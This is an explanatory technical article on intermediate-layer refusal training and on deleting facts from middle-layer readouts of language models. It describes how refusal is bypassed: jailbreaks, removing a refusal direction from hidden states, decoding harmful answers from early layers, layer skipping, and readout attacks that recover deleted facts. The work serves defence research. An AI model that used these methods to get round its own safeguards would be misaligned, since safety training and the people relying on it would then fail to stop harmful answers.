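# Training language models to refuse at intermediate layers

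## How a refusal can be read from, and trained into, a middle layer

Intermediate-layer refusal training fine-tunes a language model to turn down harmful requests. Developers normally teach refusal by scoring only the text produced from the model's last layer. This method also converts the internal states of earlier layers into predictions and scores those, so that the model favors refusal at those layers as well as in its final output. Researchers hope that a prompt that defeats refusal at one layer will not defeat it at all of them. They have tested the idea in only a few experiments, mostly on small models with public weights. Much of the method comes from older work on inspecting what a network has computed partway through and on making networks faster by stopping their computation early.

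### From hidden state to next word

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network that works on each position by itself. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes a change and adds it:

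$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + F_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for one token position after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ contributes.

After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

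$$p_L = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L))$$

The model picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. A refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" therefore begins when the model assigns a high probability to its first token at the last position of the prompt.

All the hidden states have the same length, so the model's final prediction step works on any of them. The blogger nostalgebraist used it this way in 2020 and called the method the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero, which leaves $p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$. A prediction computed from a hidden state, by this or any other method, is called a readout.

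Early readouts are often wrong, partly because developers train the output matrix only on last-layer states, and earlier layers may store the same information along other directions. Belrose and colleagues got no sensible predictions from the logit lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top choice was often the token the model had just read. The lens also systematically favoured some words. Averaged over text, its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while by the same measure a small Pythia model differs by only 0.0068 bits from one about 75 times its size. To correct these errors, their tuned lens learns a matrix and an offset for each layer that bring the readout as close as possible to the final prediction. The model itself stays frozen during this process, whereas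 intermediate-layer refusal training changes it.

The tuned lens recovers only some of the loss. In a 12-layer model, *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that the raw readout predicted the next token correctly 3% of the time at the first layer, 10.8% at the seventh and 39% at the last. The tuned lens raised the first two figures to 9% and 19%, still far below the last layer's. Missing context seems to explain the rest of the shortfall. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that more than 75% of the first-layer top predictions in Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the final predictions, and that later layers changed about 80% of those early predictions. They used the tuned lens, so format is unlikely to be the main cause. After one or two attention steps, little of the sentence has reached the current position, so a common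 word is the best guess.

This difference matters for refusal because a fairly small amount of training can probably fix a mismatch of format, but training cannot easily make a layer respond to words when attention has not yet passed information about them to that layer.

Even a good readout can mislead. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the last layer, and that later layers may rely on information that never shows up as a top-ranked token. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) notes that every sense of the word "bug" shares one row of the output matrix, so the score for "bug" does not distinguish insects from software faults. The score for "sorry" is ambiguous in the same way, since the word opens condolences as well as refusals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens correlational, which is fair, though Gupta and colleagues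 offer some causal support for the tuned lens, a variant of it. They copied a hidden state from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. The change came at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to hidden states to find out what information they contain, without turning those states into words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) fitted one to the hidden state $h$ at the last prompt token in a chosen layer. It computes $s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and treats $s$ as the probability that the model is about to refuse. Before the model writes anything, their system uses confident scores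 to choose how to generate the answer. Researchers often grade probes by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. A high AUC shows that the information is present, but Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) caution in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* that this does not show that the model uses the information.

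Testing whether a model uses the information in a layer requires changing that layer's hidden states. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) took the average hidden state on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones. It repeated this for every layer and several token positions, and kept the difference that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. Adding this refusal direction to the hidden states made 13 chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it tended to stop refusal. (Azizi and colleagues sort the prompts by whether the model refused them, which gives a slightly different vector.) The best layer is often well before the last one. For example, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the direction from layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A middle layer can therefore contain a direction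 that drives refusal even where the logit lens shows no apology.

### Putting the loss at several depths

Output-only training, the ordinary kind, takes pairs of a harmful prompt $x$ and a written refusal $y$ and minimises the cross-entropy

$$R_L = -\sum_t \log p_L(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the refusal's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The loss is zero if the model gives every token of the refusal probability 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero. It does not take much data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments, puts the necessary share of refusal pairs at about 5% of the training set, often enough for safe responses to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

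A model trained only on refusals learns to refuse many harmless requests too, so developers add a loss on harmless data. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) weighted the refusal loss by $\alpha$ and the loss on harmless data by $1-\alpha$. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from the training prompts, so that a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open it legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these rewrites before training. After training with $\alpha = 1$ it refused all of them, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ it still refused 71%.

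The choice of harmless data also strongly affected how often the model refused harmless requests. When the harmless set was about 22,000 general instructions, the model refused 96% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. Replacing that set with 248 examples built from the harmless rewrites cut refusals to 1%, but raised the attack success rate from 0–1.4% to 2–8%.

The multi-depth version puts the same refusal loss on more than one readout:

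$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell \in S} w_\ell R_\ell + \lambda H$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen layers, $R_\ell$ is the refusal loss computed from the readout at layer $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ is that layer's weight. $H$ is the loss on harmless data and $\lambda$ is its weight. When $S$ contains only the last layer, the formula reduces to output-only training. The formula summarises a family of methods, each with its own version. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, train the readouts of the last few layers to refuse. Azizi and colleagues use models that reuse their layers, and pick one depth at random for each training example.

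The weights matter because equal weights can put most of the training pressure on the layer with the least context. Suppose the refusal starts with "Sorry", and the readouts give that token a probability of 0.9 at the last layer, 0.5 at a middle layer and 0.1 at an early one. The losses are the negative natural logarithms, which are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303. With equal weights, the early layer supplies 74% of the total loss and the last layer about 3%. Training follows the gradient, which is slightly less uneven. The push on the token's logit at each readout is proportional to one minus its probability, so the early layer gets 60% of the push. This could cause problems because a layer that cannot yet separate harmful requests from harmless ones can lower its loss most simply by favouring "Sorry" for both.

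Smaller weights on early layers counteract this. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) and *BitSkip* (2025) both aim to speed up models, but they weight layers in opposite ways. *LayerSkip* applies a multi-depth loss to ordinary text, with weights that rise roughly with the square of depth because prediction is easier in later layers. At its strongest setting for early layers, layers 8, 16 and 32 of a 32-layer model get weights in the ratio 28 : 120 : 496. *BitSkip* gives early layers more weight by dividing one by the layer's number, which gives 4 : 2 : 1 for the same layers. The table applies both rules to the toy losses above.

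| Weights | Early (layer 8) | Middle (layer 16) | Last (layer 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 74% | 22% | 3% |
| Rising with depth, from Elhoushi and colleagues | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| Falling with depth, from *BitSkip* | 86% | 13% | 1% |

### What becomes of the readout after training

A developer who has trained a middle-layer readout can discard it, count its output as one vote, or use it as the model's output. These options give quite different kinds of protection.

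The oldest practice is to discard the readout after training. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, attached two small classifiers to middle layers of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image recogniser, added their losses with a weight of 0.3, and removed both classifiers after training. Any benefit then has to come through the weights that the classifiers shared with the rest of the network. In a 32-layer language model, a loss at layer 16 adjusts layers 1 to 16, and perhaps the output matrix, but not layers 17 to 32. Those later layers can still overwrite the refusal unless the last layer's own loss prevents it. The image work also suggests that the benefit may be modest, since *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) reports that removing the lower of the two classifiers did not harm the final network.

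A model can also keep its readouts after training and combine their outputs at run time. *GuideBP* (2021), again on images, combines the scores of two auxiliary classifiers with those of the final one when the network is in use. A safety version might refuse a request whenever the readouts at enough depths indicate refusal. An attacker would then need a single prompt that fools several readouts. That is harder than fooling one only if the readouts fail on different prompts, and they may not, because they share much of their computation.

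With early exit, the middle-layer readout becomes the model's output. Elhoushi and colleagues run the first few layers, skip the rest and apply the output matrix. In one coding example on a 32-layer Llama model, they found that a token needed 23.45 layers on average, so about a quarter of the work was in principle avoidable. The case for intermediate-layer refusal training is most direct here, because the user receives exactly the prediction that the training scored, and a refusal taught only at layer 32 may not exist yet at layer 20. But better refusals from a shortened model are weak evidence that the full model has become harder to attack.

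### How experiments measure success and cost

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. This rate depends heavily on how researchers identify harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues use two scores, one for whether the answer contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and one for whether a second model judges the content safe. These scores can differ. For example, gibberish contains no apology, so a keyword count like the one Xue and colleagues use would record it as a successful attack. Keyword matching also misses refusals in unfamiliar wording, which is why *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses a model as judge. Both errors are a risk here because training or stopping at middle layers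 can change how fluently a model writes. Azizi and colleagues remove garbled answers before scoring.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful ones. The standard test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, a safe prompt about killing a Python process is matched with an unsafe one about killing a person. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, which Röttger and colleagues blamed on oversensitivity to particular words. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the test in 2026.

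Azizi and colleagues use the refusal gap, which is the share of harmful prompts the model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that answers everything. Capability benchmarks check whether the model can still do ordinary work. GSM8K tests school maths, and MMLU uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge across many subjects.

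All of these figures depend on which attacks the experimenters ran. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks. If a vote among its readouts decides whether the model refuses, an adaptive attacker who has the weights would search for a prompt that lowers the refusal probability at every depth at once. If the developer has discarded the readouts, the attacker needs to lower it only at the last layer.

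## What safety-trained models reveal when read or run at less than full depth

Training a model to refuse at intermediate layers is worthwhile only if ordinary safety training leaves refusal incomplete at those layers. Evidence that it does comes from decoding answers from early layers, fitting probes to hidden states, and running models with some layers skipped.

### Answers decoded from early layers

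In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) took harmful prompts that two chat models had refused and made the models answer again from an early layer. The models were Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B, both from 2023 and each with 40 layers. The prompts came from AdvBench, a set of 500 bluntly harmful instructions. The researchers added a system prompt asking for harmless answers and kept only the prompts that drew a stock refusal phrase, 169 for Llama 2 and 157 for Vicuna. They then took the hidden state at the last prompt position after one of the first five layers and sent it directly to the final prediction step to produce the first token of a new answer. Three people from a pool of 1,933 rated each answer as harmful, safe or uninformative.

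Both models, especially Vicuna, produced more harmful answers this way than at full depth. They also produced more uninformative ones. The paper shows the rates for each of the five layers in a bar chart but doesn't give the numbers. The raters often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.324, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that early layers encode harmful information and that safeguards appear in later layers. Their design does not fully support this, because only the first token came from the early layer and the full model wrote the rest. A first token from so early is mostly noise. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) reports that words with a positive or negative tone typically emerge around layers 16 to 24 and then turn into the opening of the reply. In the raters' instructions, one sample answer opens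 with the fragment "tery" and goes on to a numbered plan, while another opens with "publicly" and then refuses.

So the full 40-layer model wrote the harmful plan after a stray word replaced the usual opening. This looks like a different weakness from a refusal that is shallow in layers. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) traces it to the problem described in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), that safety training can concentrate on the first few tokens of the reply.

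A second experiment in *Who's asking?*, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, used later layers and 100 prompts that another model had reworded to look less harmful. About a tenth of the prompts ended up harmless. Llama 2 answered 39% of the prompts at full depth and 56% when the first token was decoded from layers after the 13th, as judged by a language model. But the 56% counts a prompt as answered if any of 13 depths produced an answer, whereas the full model had one attempt per prompt. The best single depth, layer 25, reached 40%, about the same as the full model.

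The pooled figure suggests that different prompts get through at different depths. Some of the increase from pooling could come from the extra tries, but pooling added only about 4% when the researchers shifted hidden states instead of cutting the computation short, so extra tries may not explain all of it. This is mildly encouraging for a defence in which several readouts vote. However, assessing such a defence requires the share of prompts answered at every depth, and the paper gives the share answered at one or more depths.

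### What probes find, and what the model does with it

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe after every layer of three models, always at the last prompt token. They used about 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and had a language model write extra examples so that harmful and harmless prompts would share the same styles. The table gives the share of test prompts the probes classified correctly.

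| Model | Layers | After layer 1 | Best in first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 88.9% | 99.3% (layer 10) |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 36 | 89.0% | 99.2% (layer 17) |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 64 | 88.2% | 99.5% (layer 32) |

These accuracies are very high, but the labels came from the prompt collections, not from how each model responded. The probes learned to distinguish prompts that a model should refuse from ordinary ones, which is close to distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. An accuracy of 88–89% after a single layer suggests that vocabulary alone is enough to classify most of the prompts.

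*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to separate questions the model declined from questions it answered wrongly. The probes' accuracy rose steadily with depth and peaked at the last layer. This is one small model, and declining a question about an unknown fact is not the same as refusing a harmful request, but the pattern is what one would expect if recognition happens in earlier layers and the decision in later ones.

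Mishra and colleagues separated recognition from decision more carefully, in 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their test compares two models, A and B, on the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that a score computed from A's hidden states is higher on a prompt that A refused than on one that A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. Then

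$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

A score that measures only how harmful a prompt is, in the same way for both models, can't be used to tell which of them refused, so its $\Pi_{AB}$ is 0. A score that matched each model's behaviour perfectly would get 1. For comparison, the probability that the reply opens with a typical refusal word gets 0.45 to 0.49.

On this test and two others, scores taken at the end of the user's instruction were largely independent of what the model went on to do, while scores taken a few tokens later, just before the reply, tracked the model's own decision. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a consistent result in GPT-OSS, where the directions for harm and for refusal were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.16).

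A next-word readout has to work at the position just before the reply. At that position, Mishra and colleagues' scores caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's own refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. Part of that gain came from refusals that keyword matching had missed. Readouts that mostly repeat the model's decision will tend to fail on the same prompts, which is a problem for a vote among them.

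Information that a probe detects can go unused or be outweighed in later layers. In *SafeDepth*, a study of models that skip layers, Li and Harris (2026) report that a probe for harmful intent reached an AUC of 0.946 at layer 16 of 32. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 got harmful answers even though the probe flagged them at layer 20.

The words of a refusal appear late in the network. Howard and colleagues applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. At layer 18, neither "sorry" nor the "cannot" or "can't" that follows it ranked first in any of the refusals. They caution that this does not show where the model decides whether to refuse. A refusal loss at layer 18 would therefore require the model to turn its information about harm into refusal words at an earlier layer than it does without that training.

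Harmful words can also appear in the middle layers of a model that refuses. In *DangerLens*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found words such as "phishing" and "credentials" in middle-layer readouts of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. This is not alarming in itself, since a model has to represent phishing to refuse to help with it.

The researchers gave two copies of each model the same safety training, but first trained one copy on 1,000 harmful examples. Both copies then refused nearly everything. The exposed copy still had slightly more harmful words among its top 20 candidate words, mainly in the middle and later layers, and it lost its refusals faster when the researchers later trained both copies on harmful examples. The largest average difference was only about 0.1 words per 20, but it suggests that output-only training can leave traces of the harmful training that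 the final answers do not show.

### Skipping layers

Some systems save computation by letting a token skip layers that seem unnecessary for it. Unlike early exit, this still takes the prediction from the last layer. FlexiDepth lets tokens skip whole layers between the 17th and the 32nd, while DiffSkip skips only the small network inside a layer. Li and Harris tested both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. The full model gave harmful answers to 8.33% of them, FlexiDepth to 41.67% and DiffSkip to 31.25%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 96 prompts, which would mean 8, 40 and 30 harmful answers.

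FlexiDepth provides better evidence than DiffSkip. DiffSkip fell into repetitive loops on 91.67% of these prompts, which makes its rate of harmful answers hard to interpret, while FlexiDepth looped on 4.17%. To test whether skipping layers caused the harmful answers, Li and Harris forced FlexiDepth to run every layer. Its rate of harmful answers fell to 7.6%, about the same as the original model's, which shows that the model could still refuse and that skipping had suppressed its refusals.

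Most of the increase in harmful answers came from using fewer layers while the model read the prompt. Running all layers for the prompt alone cut the rate of harmful answers to 9.6%, while running them all for the answer alone left it at 36.4%. These rates appear to come from 250 prompts rather than 96, so the comparison with 41.67% may be inexact. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the rate fell from 11.9% to 5.0% with all layers for the prompt alone, but rose to 13.2% with all layers for the answer alone. Using all layers only for the prompt also made the model more cautious in general, raising its refusals of safe prompts in XSTest from 12.0% to 27.6%. Refusals fell to 7.2% when the answer used all layers too.

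Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time during prompt reading. Before any layer was restored, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 50.0% of the prompts used in this test. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 cut the rate to 21.9%, restoring layer 23 cut it to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Restoring some other layers made the model worse. The rates are consistent with a sample as small as 32 prompts, so the small changes may reflect only one or two answers, but a drop from 16 harmful answers to 7 is harder to attribute to chance.

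Restoring a removed layer can make a model less safe, because the vector that the layer adds may not favour refusal. *First Token Matters* (2026) used the logit lens on a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. In the last layers, the probability of "Okay" rose to as much as 0.64 while refusal words lost rank, even on prompts that the model ended up refusing. A restored layer also receives a hidden state that other layers have not processed in the usual way. Most refusals survive such changes. When Li and Harris removed a single later layer, 6 refusals turned into harmful answers and 170 did not.

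Their remedy, SafeDepth, leaves the original model frozen. It adds a small substitute network $A_\ell$ for each layer and a router that decides, for every token at every layer, which of the two to run:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \begin{cases} F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) & \text{if the router runs the layer} \\ A_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) & \text{if it skips the layer} \end{cases}$$

The router first learns to skip layers while keeping the text close to the full model's. In the safety training that follows, the researchers take each request that still gets a harmful answer, change the router's choice at one layer, generate the answer again, and narrow the change down to single tokens. Changes that lead to a safe and complete answer become training examples, whether they add or remove computation. The researchers also use harmless requests to check for new refusals.

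| Test | Full model | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% | 30.21% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 45.56% | 25.25% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts, WildJailbreak | 21.88% | 5.47% | 7.81% | 8.59% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts, XSTest | 4.40% | 12.00% | 12.00% | 4.00% |
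| Correct answers, MMLU | 66.95% | 65.52% | 63.43% | 58.79% |
| Correct answers, GSM8K | 70.36% | 65.66% | 63.28% | 66.64% |

SafeDepth clearly improves on FlexiDepth without refusing everything, but it remains much less safe than the full model against jailbreaks. Its 30.21% on WildJailbreak probably amounts to one fewer harmful answer than DiffSkip's, even though the safety training used prompts from the same collection. It also loses eight points on MMLU. SafeDepth did about 30% less computation than the full model on GSM8K but about 35% more on the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, where its answers were twice as long.

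### When an early readout matters

None of these results shows that a model is unsafe when it runs normally at full depth. A harmful readout at layer 5 or layer 20 can hurt someone only if a person or system uses it, or if it affects the final answer.

Some systems save time by exiting at an early layer and using its readout. Related shortcuts can also make models less safe. Azizi and colleagues found that models that reuse their layers refuse less when they run fewer loops. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) found more harmful answers when models that accept images exit the image encoder early. Early readouts are less risky in Elhoushi and colleagues' LayerSkip, which can draft tokens at an early layer and have the later layers check them, so a harmful draft does no harm if the full model rejects it. Attackers who have the weights can stop at any layer, but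 safer early readouts offer little protection against them because they can also delete the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did.

Training intermediate layers to refuse is less obviously useful for layer skipping, because the output still comes from the last layer. Training layer 16 to refuse might help FlexiDepth, which skips only later layers. Li and Harris did not try this, and SafeDepth does not train any middle-layer readout to refuse.

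The effect on the final answer follows from the way layers add up. If $w$ is the row of the output matrix for "Sorry", then, leaving aside the rescaling before the last step, the token's final score is

$$w \cdot h_L = w \cdot h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} w \cdot F_k(h_{k-1})$$

A refusal loss at layer $\ell$ raises the first term. The final score would rise equally, giving a jailbreak more to overcome, if the later layers kept contributing the same amount, but their contribution could shrink. Suppose the score is 12, with 2 from the layers up to $\ell$ and 10 from the rest. Training could raise the first part to 8 while the second falls to 4. The middle layer would then look much safer, but the final score would still be 12.

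Li and Harris's 62 flagged but answered prompts are probably the best argument that the method could do better than this, because they show that information about harm was present, and a middle-layer loss might connect it to refusal. Output-only training could in principle make the same connection, because its gradient reaches every layer. Deciding between the two methods requires training two copies of a model on the same refusals, one with the middle-layer loss and one without, and testing both at full depth on attacks absent from training.

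## Deleting facts from intermediate-layer predictions

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) made an early attempt to protect a language model with a loss on readouts at several depths. They tried to delete single facts from the model's weights, rather than train it to refuse, so that nobody could recover the facts even by inspecting its hidden states. They compared losses on middle-layer readouts with losses on the final output alone, and tested both against attacks that the training had not covered.

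### How a deleted answer survives in the middle layers

Most of the experiments used GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. The facts came from CounterFact, a set of factual sentences to complete, and zsRE, a set of short questions based on Wikipedia. The researchers kept only facts that GPT-J knew and that had one-token answers, which left 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. They deleted one fact at a time with two existing editing methods. ROME makes a small change to one weight matrix in layer 6, and MEMIT spreads its change over layers 5 to 7.

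The usual way to suppress a fact is to train the model to answer with something else, in this case the word "dummy". This worked almost perfectly by ordinary measures. But when Patil and colleagues applied the logit lens to the edited model, the deleted answer was often among the most likely tokens in the middle layers and dropped out only near the end of the network. Their illustration shows this pattern for the deleted answer "Spain".

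They built two attacks on this pattern and allowed each 20 guesses. An attacker may be able to check guesses one by one, as with passwords, or may act on all of them, for example by harassing someone at several possible email addresses. The Head Projection attack collects the four most likely tokens from each of layers 17 to 21. The Probability Delta attack collects the tokens whose probability rises most from one layer to the next. A third attack asks the question in four wordings and samples five answers to each, so it needs no access to hidden states. After the "dummy" edit with ROME, the three attacks recovered 37%, 38% and 29% of the CounterFact facts.

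### Two losses on the middle layers

Both defences extend the edit's objective to a set of layers $S$. Let $p_\ell(v)$ be the probability that the logit lens gives token $v$ at layer $\ell$. The Max-Entropy defence makes each readout as uncertain as possible by maximising

$$-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell \in S}\sum_{v} p_\ell(v)\log p_\ell(v)$$

Each layer's term is largest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely.

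The Head Projection defence only pushes the answer $a$ out of the top candidates. If $p_\ell^{(k)}$ is the probability of the $k$-th likeliest token and $m$ is a margin, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell \in S}\max\left(0,\; p_\ell(a) - p_\ell^{(k)} + m\right)$$

A layer stops contributing to this loss once the answer's probability is at least $m$ below that of the $k$-th token.

$S$ contained layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28 in GPT-J, layers 23 to 32 in Llama-2-7B, and layers 36 to 48 in GPT2-XL. Each set included the last layer so that the protection reached the final output.

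The weights that changed in GPT-J all come before the first of these readouts. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this placement is sensible. In that work, unlearning at layer 30 left the knowledge readable inside the model, while unlearning at layers 9 and 16 cut recall of the English facts to 1.5%.

### Whether the protection carried over to other attacks

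The table shows the share of CounterFact facts that each attack recovered from GPT-J after a ROME edit. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on random facts and on related ones (the same kind of fact with the same answer).

| Training objective | Head Projection attack | Probability Delta attack | Rephrased questions | Loss, random facts | Loss, related facts |
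|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Make the answer unlikely at the output | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Head Projection defence | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| Max-Entropy defence | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Make the answer unlikely for rephrasings too | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% | 0.7 | 6.2 |

Max-Entropy nearly eliminated recovery from the readouts but did not reduce recovery through rephrased questions. Compared with making the answer unlikely only at the output, it cut the number of facts recovered by the Head Projection attack from 130 to 10, while the number recovered by rephrasing rose from 134 to 164.

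One might suspect that the output-only edit resisted rephrasing better because it was more forceful, since it also did more damage to related facts. This may be part of the explanation, but the gap was even larger with MEMIT, where both edits cost 3.3 points on related facts. The other combinations of model, data and editing method gave these results:

| Setting | Head Projection attack: output only | Head Projection defence | Max-Entropy | Rephrased questions: output only | Head Projection defence | Max-Entropy |
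|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 39.2% | 19.4% | 34.2% | 34.1% | 42.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 41.4% | 31.3% | 2.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 42.5% | 53.5% | 39.9% | 22.2% | 28.2% | 29.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | 15.9% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 51.4% | 55.1% | 52.9% |
| GPT2-XL, ROME, CounterFact | 35.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
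| GPT2-XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 55.6% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 18.0% | 18.1% |

A middle-layer loss did not noticeably reduce the recovery of deleted facts by rephrasing the question in any of these settings, probably because it adds readouts of the same prompt rather than new prompts. If a reworded question produces a hidden state at layer 6 that the edit barely affects, the answer can pass through all the later layers as before.

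Training on five rephrasings of each question, meant to defend against rephrasing attacks, made the answer much easier to find in GPT-J's middle layers. It didn't even stop those attacks unless the attacker used exactly the wordings from training. A more forceful version made rephrasing recover the answer less often but lowered accuracy on related facts by 27.8 points.

Protection against one readout attack did not always extend even to the other. With the Head Projection defence, the Probability Delta attack could still recover a fifth of the facts, perhaps because an answer's probability can rise sharply between layers without the answer reaching the top few predictions. Max-Entropy stopped both attacks in GPT-J with ROME, but in GPT2-XL with ROME the Probability Delta attack still recovered 41.4% of facts, about the same as with output-only training.

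These results all depend on specialised editing methods. When Patil and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same weight matrix of GPT-J, with a tight limit on how far the weights could move, the two middle-layer losses had almost no effect, and the answer's probability at the output fell by 0.2% or less. Similar losses may also have little effect in refusal training, which normally relies on fine-tuning, though usually with much more freedom to change the weights.

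### Later tests of the same losses

Fine-tuning did much better two years later. In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) used a rank-one adapter in the seventh layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B to delete the model's answers to 500 questions about images. For their hardest rewordings, they put a jailbreak prompt before the question.

| Training objective | Head Projection attack | Question with jailbreak prompt | Question and image both changed |
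|---|---|---|---|
| Make the answer unlikely at the output | 30.0% | 39.0% | 45.5% |
| Head Projection defence | 3.6% | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Max-Entropy defence | 18.5% | 40.2% | 43.1% |
| Make the answer unlikely for rephrasings too | 15.9% | 23.7% | 32.2% |

This time the protection carried over in both directions. The Head Projection defence cut recovery by jailbreak prompts by about three quarters, and training on rephrasings roughly halved recovery from the readouts. But Max-Entropy, the better defence in most of the GPT-J tests, barely helped against changed questions. It also removed less of the answer's probability at the output (88%, against 99.9% for Head Projection), so a weaker edit may explain part of the difference. Head Projection lowered accuracy on random questions by 3.2 points, compared with 0.1 for output-only training. The experiment shows that a middle-layer loss can help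 against unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't explain why the loss helped here and not in 2023.

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, made the task harder by deleting many private strings from Llama-3-8B at once. They scored resistance to the logit lens from 0, when a deleted string is easy to find in some layer, to 100, when part of it is outside the top 100 tokens in every layer. Head Projection scored 3 and Max-Entropy 5 on invented social security numbers, compared with 64 and 70 on real email addresses.

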